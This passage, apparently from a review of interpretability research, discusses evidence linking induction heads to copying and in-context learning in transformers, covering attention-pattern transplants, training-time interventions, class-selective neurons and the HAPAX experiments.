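Baherwani and colleagues provide some evidence that the heads are not specific to one prompt. For seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, they repeated the selection with different copying prompts. On average, two prompts shared about six of their 16 heads, almost five times as many as random selection would give. In one run, though, they shared only two, little more than chance. A stronger test would choose heads using one set of prompts, transplant their patterns on another set, and compare the effect with that of transplanting the patterns of 16 random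 heads.

Even a successful transplant would support only the operation claim, because it would not show why the model learned the transplanted patterns or whether it would have gained the capability another way later.

The same study did intervene during training, on artificial tasks where the right attention pattern is known. In one, each of 16 output bits depended on eight bits of a random 16-bit input. An ordinary small transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the team biased its heads towards the correct input bits. Finding where to attend was clearly the obstacle. But each task's attention pattern depended on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to search every new text for a match. Baherwani and colleagues caution that patterns that depend on the text's content may behave differently.

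They also tried to encourage the circuit indirectly. Before training 160-million-parameter models on text, they briefly trained them on artificial sequences of either matching brackets or grids that change by simple rules. With four seeds, the models then learned to complete a repeated word sooner, even counting the extra training, but showed no consistent gain in continuing a numbered list. If the extra training had sped up learning in general, it should have helped with both tasks. The experiment did not test whether induction heads caused the difference.

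### When agreement earns confidence

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers can be confident in a link between a mechanism and a behaviour once they have confirmed it throughout training and across different settings. They cite the grammar experiment as an example. They also call induction heads a success story for this approach, but note that later work has complicated the link between induction heads and in-context learning.

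Class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one category of output, are a cautionary example. Researchers once thought they were a promising way to understand networks. Later experiments found that these neurons could harm performance, and studies of training found that they emerge at an early stage, after which the network no longer needs them. Someone who studied only the finished network could have wrongly concluded that it still relied on them.

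Agreement between results is most informative when the experimental settings differ in ways that would expose a rival explanation. Results from the two sizes of HAPAX model agree, but both models were trained under the same rule against repetition, so the results share its bias, and adding a third size under that rule would not remove it.

Three interventions connect the token-loss difference to induction or copying. Smeared keys changed the architecture, ablations changed finished models, and HAPAX changed the loss. Their agreement is more useful because each method has its own side effects. The interventions did not consistently connect few-shot accuracy on new answers to copying. Suppressing copying left that accuracy largely intact, and adding copying exercises did not reliably raise it.
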